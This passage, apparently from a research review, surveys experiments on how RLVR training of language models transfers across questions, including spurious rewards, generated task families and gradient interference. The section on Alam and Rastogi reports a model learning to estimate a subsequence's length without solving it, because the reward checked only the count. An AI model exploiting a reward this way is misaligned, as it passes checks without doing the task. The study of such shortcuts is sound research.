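In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward but kept the same training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR collection, which was also the source of Wang and colleagues' questions. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

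| Reward for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Rad and colleagues' analysis of faulty checkers implies that rewarding answers by coin toss should have no effect on average, and that rewarding only wrong answers should make the model worse on the training questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured largely sound working. The model also had to state an answer to earn the reward.

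Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards also mostly failed to raise scores on Llama and OLMo models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* replicated the experiments and again found gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but either little effect or harm on a Llama model. The gains were marginal on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which started from a higher score.

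Part of the explanation is the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 95%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, or nearly half the observed gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

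This resembles the theory of strategy choice by Chen, Li and Zou, except that a random reward can't identify the more successful pattern. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each step. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, further rewards for it have no effect, but penalties still do. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so this limit holds back only less likely tokens. The net effect favours what the model already tends to do, which happened to work well for this model. When they removed clipping, the code habit and accuracy no longer rose consistently, and results varied widely between random seeds.

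Later studies dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two alternative explanations. One is that the model had seen the test questions in pretraining. The other is that strong models of any family gain from random rewards, since the clipping bias is too small to matter. The review describes the question as open.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorised. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from early in the training on selected high-quality data that followed. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

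| Source of the responses | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses, so their quality can't be the whole explanation. But the gains varied widely between runs. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, one run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

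In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real arithmetic problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Neither the random tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must have had the ability before training. Because the 68.5% comes from the best run, it doesn't show how much a typical run improves accuracy.

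### When one question is not enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that whether such results hold depends on how well the base model can already do the task, which they call model-task alignment and measure by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics questions and on logic puzzles from SynLogic, a generator with 35 puzzle types. They tested the models trained on puzzles on Operation, a set of questions about newly defined arithmetic operations. The table shows some of the Qwen results.

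| Training | MATH500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| Full set, format reward | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 |
| Full set, random reward | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| One selected question, correct reward | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| Full set, correct reward | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 |

Training on one question produced most of the full set's gain on MATH500 and Operation but no gain on SynLogic, where the full set added 41 points. The full set also raised the Llama model's SynLogic score, from 0.8% to 21.0%, while training on one puzzle left it unchanged. Wu and colleagues rate Llama's alignment on mathematics as weak. Its mathematics score rose by 6.1 points with the full set but fell with one selected question or random rewards.

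Memorisation of test questions can't explain all the gains from poor rewards. Given the first 60% of an Operation question, neither model ever reproduced the rest, but random rewards still raised both models' scores on that test. Wu and colleagues conclude that alignment predicts these gains better than contamination does.

The prediction has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by almost 9 points despite weak alignment. They lowered its score on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, from 45.2% to 32.7%, although its initial pass@1 was higher there than on MATH500. Comparing only two models also makes it hard to separate alignment from other differences in pretraining. Mao and colleagues found that accuracy before training can be a poor predictor of accuracy after it. Two OLMo checkpoints started at 3.5% on arithmetic, but with correct rewards the best run from one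 reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

The overall SynLogic score is a poor measure of transfer from one puzzle. If all 35 types count equally, mastering one type completely adds less than 3 points. The models also never solved the selected puzzle in their initial rollouts, so at first it produced no learning signal.

For a more direct test, Wu and colleagues trained each model on single puzzles that it had solved at least once in 16 attempts. They measured success on new puzzles of the same type separately from success on other types. Success on the training puzzle rose within a few dozen steps. It also rose on new puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. Each type may need its own answer format, which could explain part of this pattern. But format alone seems unlikely to explain it, because rewarding format across the full puzzle set left Qwen's SynLogic score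 at 1.5%.

### Eliciting ability and learning from questions

All these gains count as positive transfer, but they differ in how much they depended on the training questions. For Qwen models on older mathematics benchmarks, a few examples or a format reward produced much of the gain. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that updating 13 parameters was enough to raise scores by a large amount. A score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model learned any mathematics from its training set. In their revised abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

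The SynLogic results are better evidence of learning, because training on a single puzzle or with a format reward had much less effect than training on the full set with correct answers. But the base models must have solved some puzzles before training, or there would have been nothing for the reward to reinforce. So the difference between eliciting an ability and learning one is partly a matter of degree.

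The range of questions on which a model improves is another clue to what it learned. Training on the sail question improved results in every MATH500 subject, as one would expect if the model had learned a general habit such as finishing its answers. Training on a single logic puzzle improved results only on puzzles of the same type, which suggests that the model learned a method specific to that type, or learned to use one it already had.

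## Experiments on computer-generated task families

The logic puzzles in those single-puzzle experiments came from a generator, a program that writes new questions and checks the answers. Generators allow the cleanest tests of transfer. The program defines the task family exactly, so nobody has to judge whether a test question is of the same kind as the training questions. It can write as many new questions as an experiment needs, and because it draws them at random, they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Its settings also control difficulty. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of over 100 generators with separate settings for difficulty (such as the number of nodes in a graph), structure and wording.

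A generator also lets researchers choose whether the test questions differ from the training questions in their numbers, their size, the combination of skills they require or the method they require. Transfer generally shrinks in that order, though with large exceptions. Almost all the scores below come from Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The changes in score during training are still informative.

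### New questions from the same generator

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models of three sizes on questions about causal graphs. Each question describes ten variables that can be 0 or 1, lists which ones influence which, and gives the probabilities. The model has to work out how likely one variable is to be 0 or 1. There are three levels of question:

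- Intervention: how likely is A if someone sets B to 1?
- Association: how likely is A if someone observes that B is 1?
- Counterfactual: C turned out to be 1. How likely would A have been if someone had set B to 0?

Intervention questions are the easiest here, because setting a variable takes less calculation than inferring what probably caused it. Counterfactual questions require both steps. For each level, the 8,000 training questions used 80 graphs and the 8,000 test questions used 200 others. An answer counted as correct only if its probabilities were within 0.01 of the true ones. The scores below leave out test questions where ignoring the intervention or observation would give the same answer.

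| Level | Model size | Before RLVR | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Association | 3B | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Association | 7B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Association | 32B | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
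| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

RLVR raised accuracy on new graphs in all nine cases, but it beat supervised fine-tuning only for the two larger models on the two easier levels. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models learned to give the answer without any working. On intervention and association questions, the 32B model did better with no further training, provided it could write out its reasoning, than it did after this fine-tuning.

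For a fairer comparison, Lu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per training question from the 7B model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. The fine-tuned model scored 75.8% on intervention questions and 40.4% on association questions, still 15 and 17 points below RLVR. Both methods reinforce the model's own correct responses, but RLVR also learns from the wrong ones and keeps sampling new responses as the model improves.

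### How the starting ability matters

The 3B model's score on intervention questions rose from 16.5% to 50.0%, but this does not look like ordinary transfer when the questions are separated by the number of variables that affect the answer.

| Relevant variables | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 24.3% | 89.8% | 61.5% | 99.9% |
| 3–4 | 10.4% | 8.6% | 52.0% | 91.6% |
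| 5–10 | 3.7% | 5.2% | 16.1% | 58.6% |

With one or two relevant variables, the model can copy the answer from the probabilities in the question. With more, it has to sum over the possible values of the other variables, a step called marginalisation. The 3B model improved only on questions that didn't require this step.

In a sample of 80 responses from the 3B model, the share that attempted any marginalisation fell from 64% before training to 20% after it. The model's attempts had rarely succeeded, so dropping them probably reduced its reward only slightly. For the 7B model, by contrast, the share of responses to the largest intervention questions that summed out one or two variables at a time rose from 40% to 97.5%. A language model sorted the responses into these categories, and its labels matched a researcher's on 37 of 40 checks.

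With the same reward and the same questions, one model learned to calculate and the other learned to stop calculating. This fits the theory of strategy choice by Chen, Li and Zou, in which training favours whichever pattern succeeds more often for the model being trained. The runs differed in length as well as model size, since the 32B model trained for a third as many steps as the others.

The standard way to answer a counterfactual question is to build two linked copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the responses they read, before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt didn't noticeably help.

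Gains on new questions also varied widely across other generated families. Sun and colleagues, who built OMEGA, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions per experiment. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 13% to 69% for rotated polygons, but only from 6% to 16% for matching letter patterns.

### Larger questions

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used satisfiability puzzles to test transfer to larger questions. A puzzle has several variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The model must find values that meet every condition. The training puzzles had 3 to 8 variables and the test puzzles had 3 to 16. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 12.9% to 70.8%, averaged over eight runs.

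The test has ten puzzles of each size, so 60 of the 140 are no larger than those in training. The overall score still shows that the training transferred to larger puzzles. The model solved about 99 puzzles (70.8%), so even if it solved all 60 smaller ones, it also solved at least 39 of the 80 larger ones. Before training, it solved 18 puzzles in total. Its accuracy on the larger puzzles therefore rose from at most 23% to at least 49%.

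OMEGA reports less uniform results. Sun and colleagues trained on the two lowest difficulty levels and tested on higher ones. In zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who has which attributes, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% at higher levels. In geometry, where the base model started below 15%, accuracy rose 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at higher levels.

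For highest common factors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, the same as before training, whether the model trained on levels 1 to 2 or 1 to 4. Euclid's algorithm works for numbers of any size, so level 5 questions don't require a new method. The model may have been using another method, or making arithmetic slips that become more frequent with longer numbers. Training on short chains did carry over to longer ones in the chain-following task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, which has no such arithmetic.

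The order of training questions can also matter. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3B model to spell words backwards. One run started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever accuracy passed 70%, while the other mixed all lengths from the start. The model learned faster in the first run and ended up better even on the longest words. This suggests that the implicit curriculum in a mixed training set, which Huang and colleagues analysed, can be slower than a deliberate one.

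### A right answer without a solution

A model can become more accurate on unseen sizes without having learned to solve the questions. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) designed two tasks that can show whether the model has learned to solve them. In activity scheduling, the model gets a list of start and finish times and must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. In the longest-increasing-subsequence task, it gets a list of numbers and must pick out the longest series that rises from left to right. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, this is 335, 452, 606.

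The model outputs both a count and the items it chose. Alam and Rastogi kept only questions with a single best selection, so a correct count with the wrong items shows that the model did not solve the question properly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward that depended only on the count. Lists had 5 to 16 entries, and the training and test sets had no list lengths in common.

In scheduling, the model got better at finding the exact selection as well as the count. Its pass@256 for the exact selection rose from 14% to 64%. When Alam and Rastogi scored only the most common response to each question, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 34% for the selection and from 24% to 68% for the count. Pass@256 was not a useful measure for the count, because the base model already scored nearly 100% by giving many different small numbers.

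For increasing subsequences, the most common count also became more accurate, but the exact selections did not improve. After a few updates, the model gave only its final answer, without any working. A small bonus for including a reasoning section kept the responses long but did not improve the selections. The model had apparently learned to estimate the length of the subsequence without finding it. Because the reward depended only on the length, a good estimate received as much reward as a solution, and this estimating skill transferred to new questions.

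To find out what the estimates depended on, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as its length and its longest rising run. On new lists, the features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the base model's. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the wrong selections, because the features include the results of simple solving procedures and of patience sorting, an algorithm that finds the correct length. A model that solved every question properly would therefore be predictable too.

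The reward partly caused the failure. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the exact selection, the share of questions for which the model's most common selection was right rose from about 8% to 42% for subsequences and from 34% to 72% for scheduling.

Even then, the written working did not reliably show how the model reached its answer. The usual scheduling algorithm first sorts the activities by finish time. Many responses began with a supposedly sorted list, but only about 2% of these lists were in the right order. A short schedule can be correct without a complete sort, so this doesn't prove that the model had no sound method. Rewarding the sorting step by itself reduced accuracy to almost zero, because the model then gave the sorted list as its final answer.

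### Related tasks and other wordings

Researchers can also use a generator library to test transfer between tasks in the same domain that need partly different methods. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one domain and tested it on another task from that domain.

| Domain of the held-out task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | +11.7 |
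| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | +7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | +6.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | +2.0 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | +3.3 |

All five scores rose, but each comes from only 50 questions and three runs. If the 150 answers were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 3.5 points for algebra and nearly 6 for algorithms and cognition, so only the algebra gain is clearly larger than chance variation. The gain in games is about five more correct answers.

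Some of these gains may have little to do with the domain. In a separate experiment with different test questions, training only on algorithmic tasks raised algebra accuracy from 24% to 53%. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that training on a single type of puzzle didn't help with other types. Training on a mixture of tasks probably makes it harder for a model to rely on methods that suit only one of them.

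Transfer between related tasks can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Lu and colleagues' 7B model scored 87.5% on intervention questions after training only on association questions, close to the 90.4% it scored after training on intervention questions. After training on intervention questions, it scored 39.7% on association questions, compared with 57.4% after training on association questions.

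Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a harder version of their puzzles, in which no values meet every condition and the model must meet as many as possible. Training on this version raised accuracy on the ordinary puzzles from 12.9% to 41.5%, while training on the ordinary puzzles raised accuracy on the harder version from 12.9% to only 17.1%.

In both cases, the harder task probably uses most of the skills that the easier one needs, but not vice versa. The symmetry of the first-order formula doesn't rule this out, because differences between the two tasks can build up over many steps.

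After training on counterfactual questions, the 7B model reached only 13.6% on them, but its accuracy on intervention questions rose from 51.0% to 86.3%. The main reason is probably that the training set included counterfactual questions where the observation and intervention make no difference to the answer. On these, the model could earn rewards and practise marginalisation without learning to handle counterfactuals. On a test set that also includes such questions, its counterfactual accuracy rose from 38% to 66%.

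Changing a puzzle's wording can hinder generalisation more than changing its size. Zhao and colleagues also wrote their puzzles as stories with the same logic as the formulas. In these stories, a chef can bake each kind of cookie either crunchy or chewy, and must give each friend at least one cookie from that friend's list.

| Training of the 14B model | Formulas | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 4.4% |
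| Formulas | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| Stories | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Both | 64.4% | 10.5% |

Training on formulas made the model better at puzzles with twice as many variables but worse at the same puzzles written as stories, where its correct answers fell from about six out of 140 to about one. To apply what it had learned to the stories, the model would have had to translate them into formulas first. Under a purely mathematical definition of a task family, both versions are the same kind of question, but the method the model learned evidently depended on the notation.

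### New combinations of skills

OMEGA also tests whether a model can combine two skills practised separately, as in the earlier example of the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, but accuracy on the combined questions typically rose by less than 6 points. If a combined question needed only two independent skills, a model with 69% accuracy on each would solve about 48% of them. Weakness in the separate skills therefore explains only part of the shortfall, although it matters for skills such as letter-pattern matching, where accuracy was 16% after training.

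Sun and colleagues deliberately chose combined questions that can't be solved by applying the two skills one after the other. To find the common divisor of two polynomials, for instance, the model has to take an idea it practised on whole numbers and apply it to expressions. In follow-up experiments, some of the original pairs of skills brought gains of 7.5 to 15 points, and replacing one or both skills with less closely related ones reduced or removed the gain.

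Training on combinations may work better. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which the ability to compose functions carried over from the training tasks to new domains. Unlike OMEGA's training sets, the training questions in that work already involved composition.

### Questions that need another method

The hardest of OMEGA's three tests uses questions that resemble the training questions but can't be solved with the method that worked on them. In training, the model might find the roots of a polynomial by trying a list of candidate fractions. In the test, it is given x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4, which requires a clever substitution. Such questions fall outside the task family, so a model can fail them and still generalise well within the family.

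Accuracy on these questions mostly stayed low after training, often at 0%. It rose by 10 points in one of the seven settings, but the model was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on some simpler variants. On matrix-rank questions, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the unfamiliar kind. This resembles question t in the earlier two-method example.

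### Dropping a method that still works

Pang and Wang found a different failure. On the harder questions, the model often stopped using the method from training, even though it would still have worked. Each question contains the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model gets an output and must find several inputs that produce it. For example, if the function takes differences between neighbouring digits, the output 22 means the two input digits differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct.

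A model can derive the inputs from the code or guess whole strings and check them. Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and tested it on 6 others. The training questions had outputs of 4 to 6 digits and asked for two inputs. Each of the 200 training steps used 16 questions from a pool of 50,000, so the model had little chance to memorise any of them.

On new functions with the same settings, the model scored about 90% and derived its answers in 85% of responses. It still scored above 80% when questions asked for three to six inputs. Accuracy fell to 6% under the largest change, to functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input. The model derived its answers in fewer than half of these responses. In most failures, it looped through guesses until it ran out of space.

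The choice of strategy seems to come early. Before the model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether the response would derive the answer or guess it. The chance baseline accounted for which function and test set the question came from.

### Training that keeps the method

The most effective remedy was to replace half of the training questions with questions about functions where every output has exactly one input. These ask for a single answer, so they resemble the test questions less than the original training set does. Pang and Wang repeated the comparison three times, with different random seeds and training data. On the functions that change the length, the averages were:

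| Training questions | Accuracy | Responses that derive the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several inputs per output | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half with one input per output | 21.7% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on the original kind of question stayed about the same. Adding more functions with several inputs per output didn't produce the improvement, so greater variety alone doesn't explain it. The new questions weren't consistently harder for the model either, judging by its rewards during training. Repeating the experiment with a different set of functions gave similar results.

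Pang and Wang explain the effect by how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. A question with N possible answers, of which M are correct, requires

D = log₂(N/M)

bits of information. There are a million strings of six digits. If 64 of them are correct, D is about 14 bits, and if only one is correct, it is about 20. Deriving one digit rules out nine tenths of the remaining strings and so supplies 3.3 bits, while a wrong guess rules out just one string. With only one correct answer, guessing therefore almost never pays.

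The paper connects this to the reward with a short proof. Let p_t be the chance that the model will reach a correct answer, given what it has written up to token t. An exact policy gradient gives the next token a credit of p_{t+1} − p_t. Over the whole response, these credits sum to the final reward minus the initial success probability. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but with large groups its average update has the same direction as the exact gradient. A reward for the final answer can therefore reinforce useful intermediate steps without checking them.

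However, the identity holds for every task and strategy, and the credit depends only on success on the training questions. If guessing works well enough on those questions, training does little to remove it, even if guessing fails on longer strings. Rad and colleagues raised the same problem in their analysis of GRPO. The questions with one correct answer help because they make the difference between deriving and guessing visible during training.

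Two other changes with the same aim made the model derive its answers more often. One cut the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, leaving fewer tokens for guessing. The other ruled out certain digits in certain positions, so fewer answers counted as correct. Both did worse overall than the mixed training set, but each beat it on some tests.

With the mixed training set, the model used the right method, deriving its answers, in over 90% of responses to the hardest questions, but still got most of them wrong. When three quarters of the training questions had a single answer, it derived its answers even more often but was less accurate than with an even mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer inputs than the question asked for, probably because it had less practice at finding several inputs.

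Pang and Wang chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model because it could learn the task without mastering it almost immediately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the original kind of question after training, so they could not study whether it kept a method it had barely learned. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 steps, which left little for further training to change. How often other models drop a working method is still unknown.

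## Experiments that follow individual questions during training

The gradient argument predicts how training on one question affects performance on another, so the most direct test is to follow individual questions through a training run and see which gain and which lose when the model trains on others. An average test score can't show this, because a five-point rise can come from a slight improvement on every question or from improvements on many questions and declines on others.

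### One training question at a time

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model family that reads images as well as text. Each model had its own three mathematics problems. It trained on the first for up to 700 steps, then on the second, then on the third. Every GRPO step used 16 rollouts of the current problem. At regular intervals, the researchers also sampled 16 responses to each of the three problems. The table shows how many were correct before and after the first stage, in which the model trained only on problem 1.

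| Model | Problem 1 (trained) | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 700 steps | 11 → 16 | 1 → 13 | 2 → 3 |
| 4B, 700 steps | 5 → 0 | 11 → 0 | 3 → 16 |
| 8B, 500 steps | 6 → 16 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 2 |

These counts are noisy. When Cui and colleagues measured one 4B checkpoint twice, it gave 5 correct responses to problem 2 the first time and 10 the second. But a rise from 1 to 13 or a fall from 11 to 0 is too large to be sampling noise. Training on one problem therefore taught the 2B model to solve another, while the 4B model learned to solve one untrained problem and stopped solving the other.

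When the 4B model was trained on problem 1, its success on that problem fell to zero while its success on problem 3 became perfect. Problem 1 combines a picture of cakes, the turning points of a cubic and a geometric sequence. Problem 3 asks in how many ways a straight stick can touch two equal disks, and has no obvious method in common with problem 1. Although a small step along the exact gradient can't lower success on the question it trains on, 16 rollouts give only a rough estimate of that gradient. These runs also had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so errors could build up over hundreds of steps.

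The 8B model then mastered problems 2 and 3, which are variants from one family. Training on problem 2 reduced its success on problem 1 from 16 to 8 out of 16, and training on problem 3 raised it to 11. The researchers then trained the model on problem 1 for another 200 steps. It again solved problem 1 every time, but its success on four problems from the other family, including problems 2 and 3, fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. The full drop had occurred by step 25, before success on problem 1 had improved, so relearning problem 1 does not fully explain it.

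The overall effect on untrained problems was still positive. Cui and colleagues had chosen the three training problems from a pool of 28. Over the three stages, the 8B model's correct responses to the whole pool rose from 37 to 128 out of 448. At least 58 of the 91 additional correct responses were to the 25 untrained problems.

Benchmark scores moved much less. After training on problem 1, the 8B model's average over four benchmarks rose from 53.2% to 54.2%, compared with 53.3% after training on a randomly chosen problem. That difference is too small to establish from single runs. Training on the sail question had produced far larger gains, but in models that often failed to finish their answers, whereas the 8B model scored 85.8% on MATH500 before training.

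### Following stored solutions through a large run

Counting successes on every question after every step would take too much computation in a run with 40,000 questions. For *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) had the base model write four responses to each training question, then tracked how the probability of these stored responses changed during training. To first order, an update on one response changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of their score vectors. The tracked changes therefore indirectly measure these inner products, which are impractical to compute for a large model. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "negative interference" for updates that make the stored correct responses less likely on average.

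Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DeepScaleR and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. In the run they analysed most closely, average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Negative interference grew over the same period. Each update also raised or lowered the probabilities of the stored responses by larger amounts, which they take as a sign that the gradients of different questions were becoming more alike. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions to the test questions were associated with larger drops in pass@128.

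However, a stored solution can become less likely while the question becomes easier for the model. The probability of a correct response is J times its share among all correct responses. Averaged over the base model's correct responses to one question, this gives

change in log-probability = log(J_new / J_base) − D

where D is never negative and measures how far the model's choice among correct responses has moved from the base model's. If success doubles from 40% to 80%, the first term is 0.69. A change in wording that makes each token 0.3% less likely amounts to a D of about 0.9 over 300 tokens, so the total is negative even though success has doubled. The two-method example showed the same thing on a small scale, when correct responses by method B became less likely as success on the question rose.

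Negative interference in this sense therefore shows that old solutions are disappearing, but not that questions are getting harder. The fall in pass@256 is better evidence of real losses, because the model no longer solves some questions that the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

### Why common solutions crowd out rare ones

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to on-policy sampling, in which the model learns only from its own responses. A rare correct response seldom appears among the rollouts, so it has little influence on the updates. If a question has two correct solutions, the one that starts out more likely gains probability faster. Penalising a wrong response shifts probability mainly to other likely responses, whether right or wrong. Questions that already have a high success rate therefore dominate training, and their interference gradually makes rare solutions to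 other questions even rarer. The paper calls this pattern "winner-take-all".

The researchers split MATH500 questions by whether accuracy on them rose or fell during training. The base model had assigned higher probability to correct solutions for the questions where accuracy rose than for those where it fell.

In this run, Qwen2.5-Math's switch from writing code to reasoning in ordinary language resembles the case of question t in the two-method example. Before training, ordinary language was more accurate on the training questions, but code was more accurate on Minerva, one of the test benchmarks. Training led the model to abandon code almost everywhere, including on Minerva questions where code had worked better. With random rewards, Shao and colleagues saw the opposite shift, towards code, on MATH-500, so the direction depends on the rewards and probably on other details of the run.

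Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF. It trains only on questions the model gets wrong when it always picks the most likely next token, which leaves out most of the easy ones. It also replaces the usual drift penalty with one that keeps the base model's own responses likely. The table compares the results on Minerva.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 16.8% | 70.7% |
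| | GRPO | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| | SELF | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| | GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| | SELF | 30.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 8.3% | 49.3% |
| | GRPO | 15.8% | 50.7% |
| | SELF | 17.0% | 57.4% |

SELF kept almost all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 and had a higher pass@256 with all three models. The researchers also report less negative interference, but that was almost certain because the new penalty directly rewards the model for keeping old responses likely. The pass@256 scores are more convincing, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of questions and how much from the penalty.

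### Hard questions that do not improve

Concentrating training on hard questions helps only if the model can learn from them. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied questions that the model had less than a 10% chance of solving before training. They call such a question unlearnable if the model produces at least one correct rollout for it during training but still solves it in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model three times and kept only the questions that were unlearnable in all three runs or learnable in all three.

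| Hard questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Learnable | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the hard questions, and the remaining 9% to 22% were learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others. "Unlearnable" is a strong word for this definition, which would include a question whose success rate rose from 1% to 9%. Chen and colleagues describe the cutoff as a working tool.

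A shortage of correct rollouts means that hard questions contribute to few training steps, but it does not seem to fully explain why some questions are unlearnable. To test this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers gave every question exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts per step, reusing earlier successes where necessary. The learnable questions improved more slowly than before, but the unlearnable ones still lagged. Training on the unlearnable questions alone, with 64 rollouts each, brought no meaningful improvement, and neither did relaxing GRPO's limits on step size or removing the drift penalty.

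Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on correct solutions from a 7B model. The small model improved on the easy and learnable questions but not on the unlearnable ones. This suggests that the unlearnable questions are difficult at least partly because of limits on what the small model can learn, and not only because of how RLVR assigns credit.

The rollouts that reach the correct answer to these questions often contain bad mathematics. One question asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The model described the region as a square, gave it two corners with negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256 and multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason. The result, 32, is correct. Rewarding this response makes the model more likely to repeat these errors, and next time they will probably not cancel out.

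GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, graded the reasoning in correct responses on a scale from 0 to 5. Before training, it gave lower grades on unlearnable questions than on learnable ones, and the difference grew during training.

### Gradients of unlearnable questions

Chen and colleagues then compared the questions' gradients before training. For 100 questions from each group, they sampled 1,000 responses per question, kept the correct ones and averaged their gradients. This average is close to g₊, which determines the sign of transfer to first order.

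Easy questions had very similar gradients, with cosine similarities above 0.7 for the Qwen model, compared with the average of 0.03 that Li and colleagues found in their multiplication network. By definition, unlearnable questions stayed below the cutoff after training on the full dataset. Their gradients had low similarity to each other and to those of easy and learnable questions. They already differed at the start of training and remained outliers at step 50.

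Some of this difference could be noise. Out of 1,000 responses, about 10 are correct for a question with a 1% success rate, compared with about 500 for a question with a 50% success rate. An average over 10 responses is less precise, and imprecision alone pulls a cosine towards zero. Noise could also explain part of the gap between unlearnable and learnable questions if the unlearnable ones started with lower success rates.

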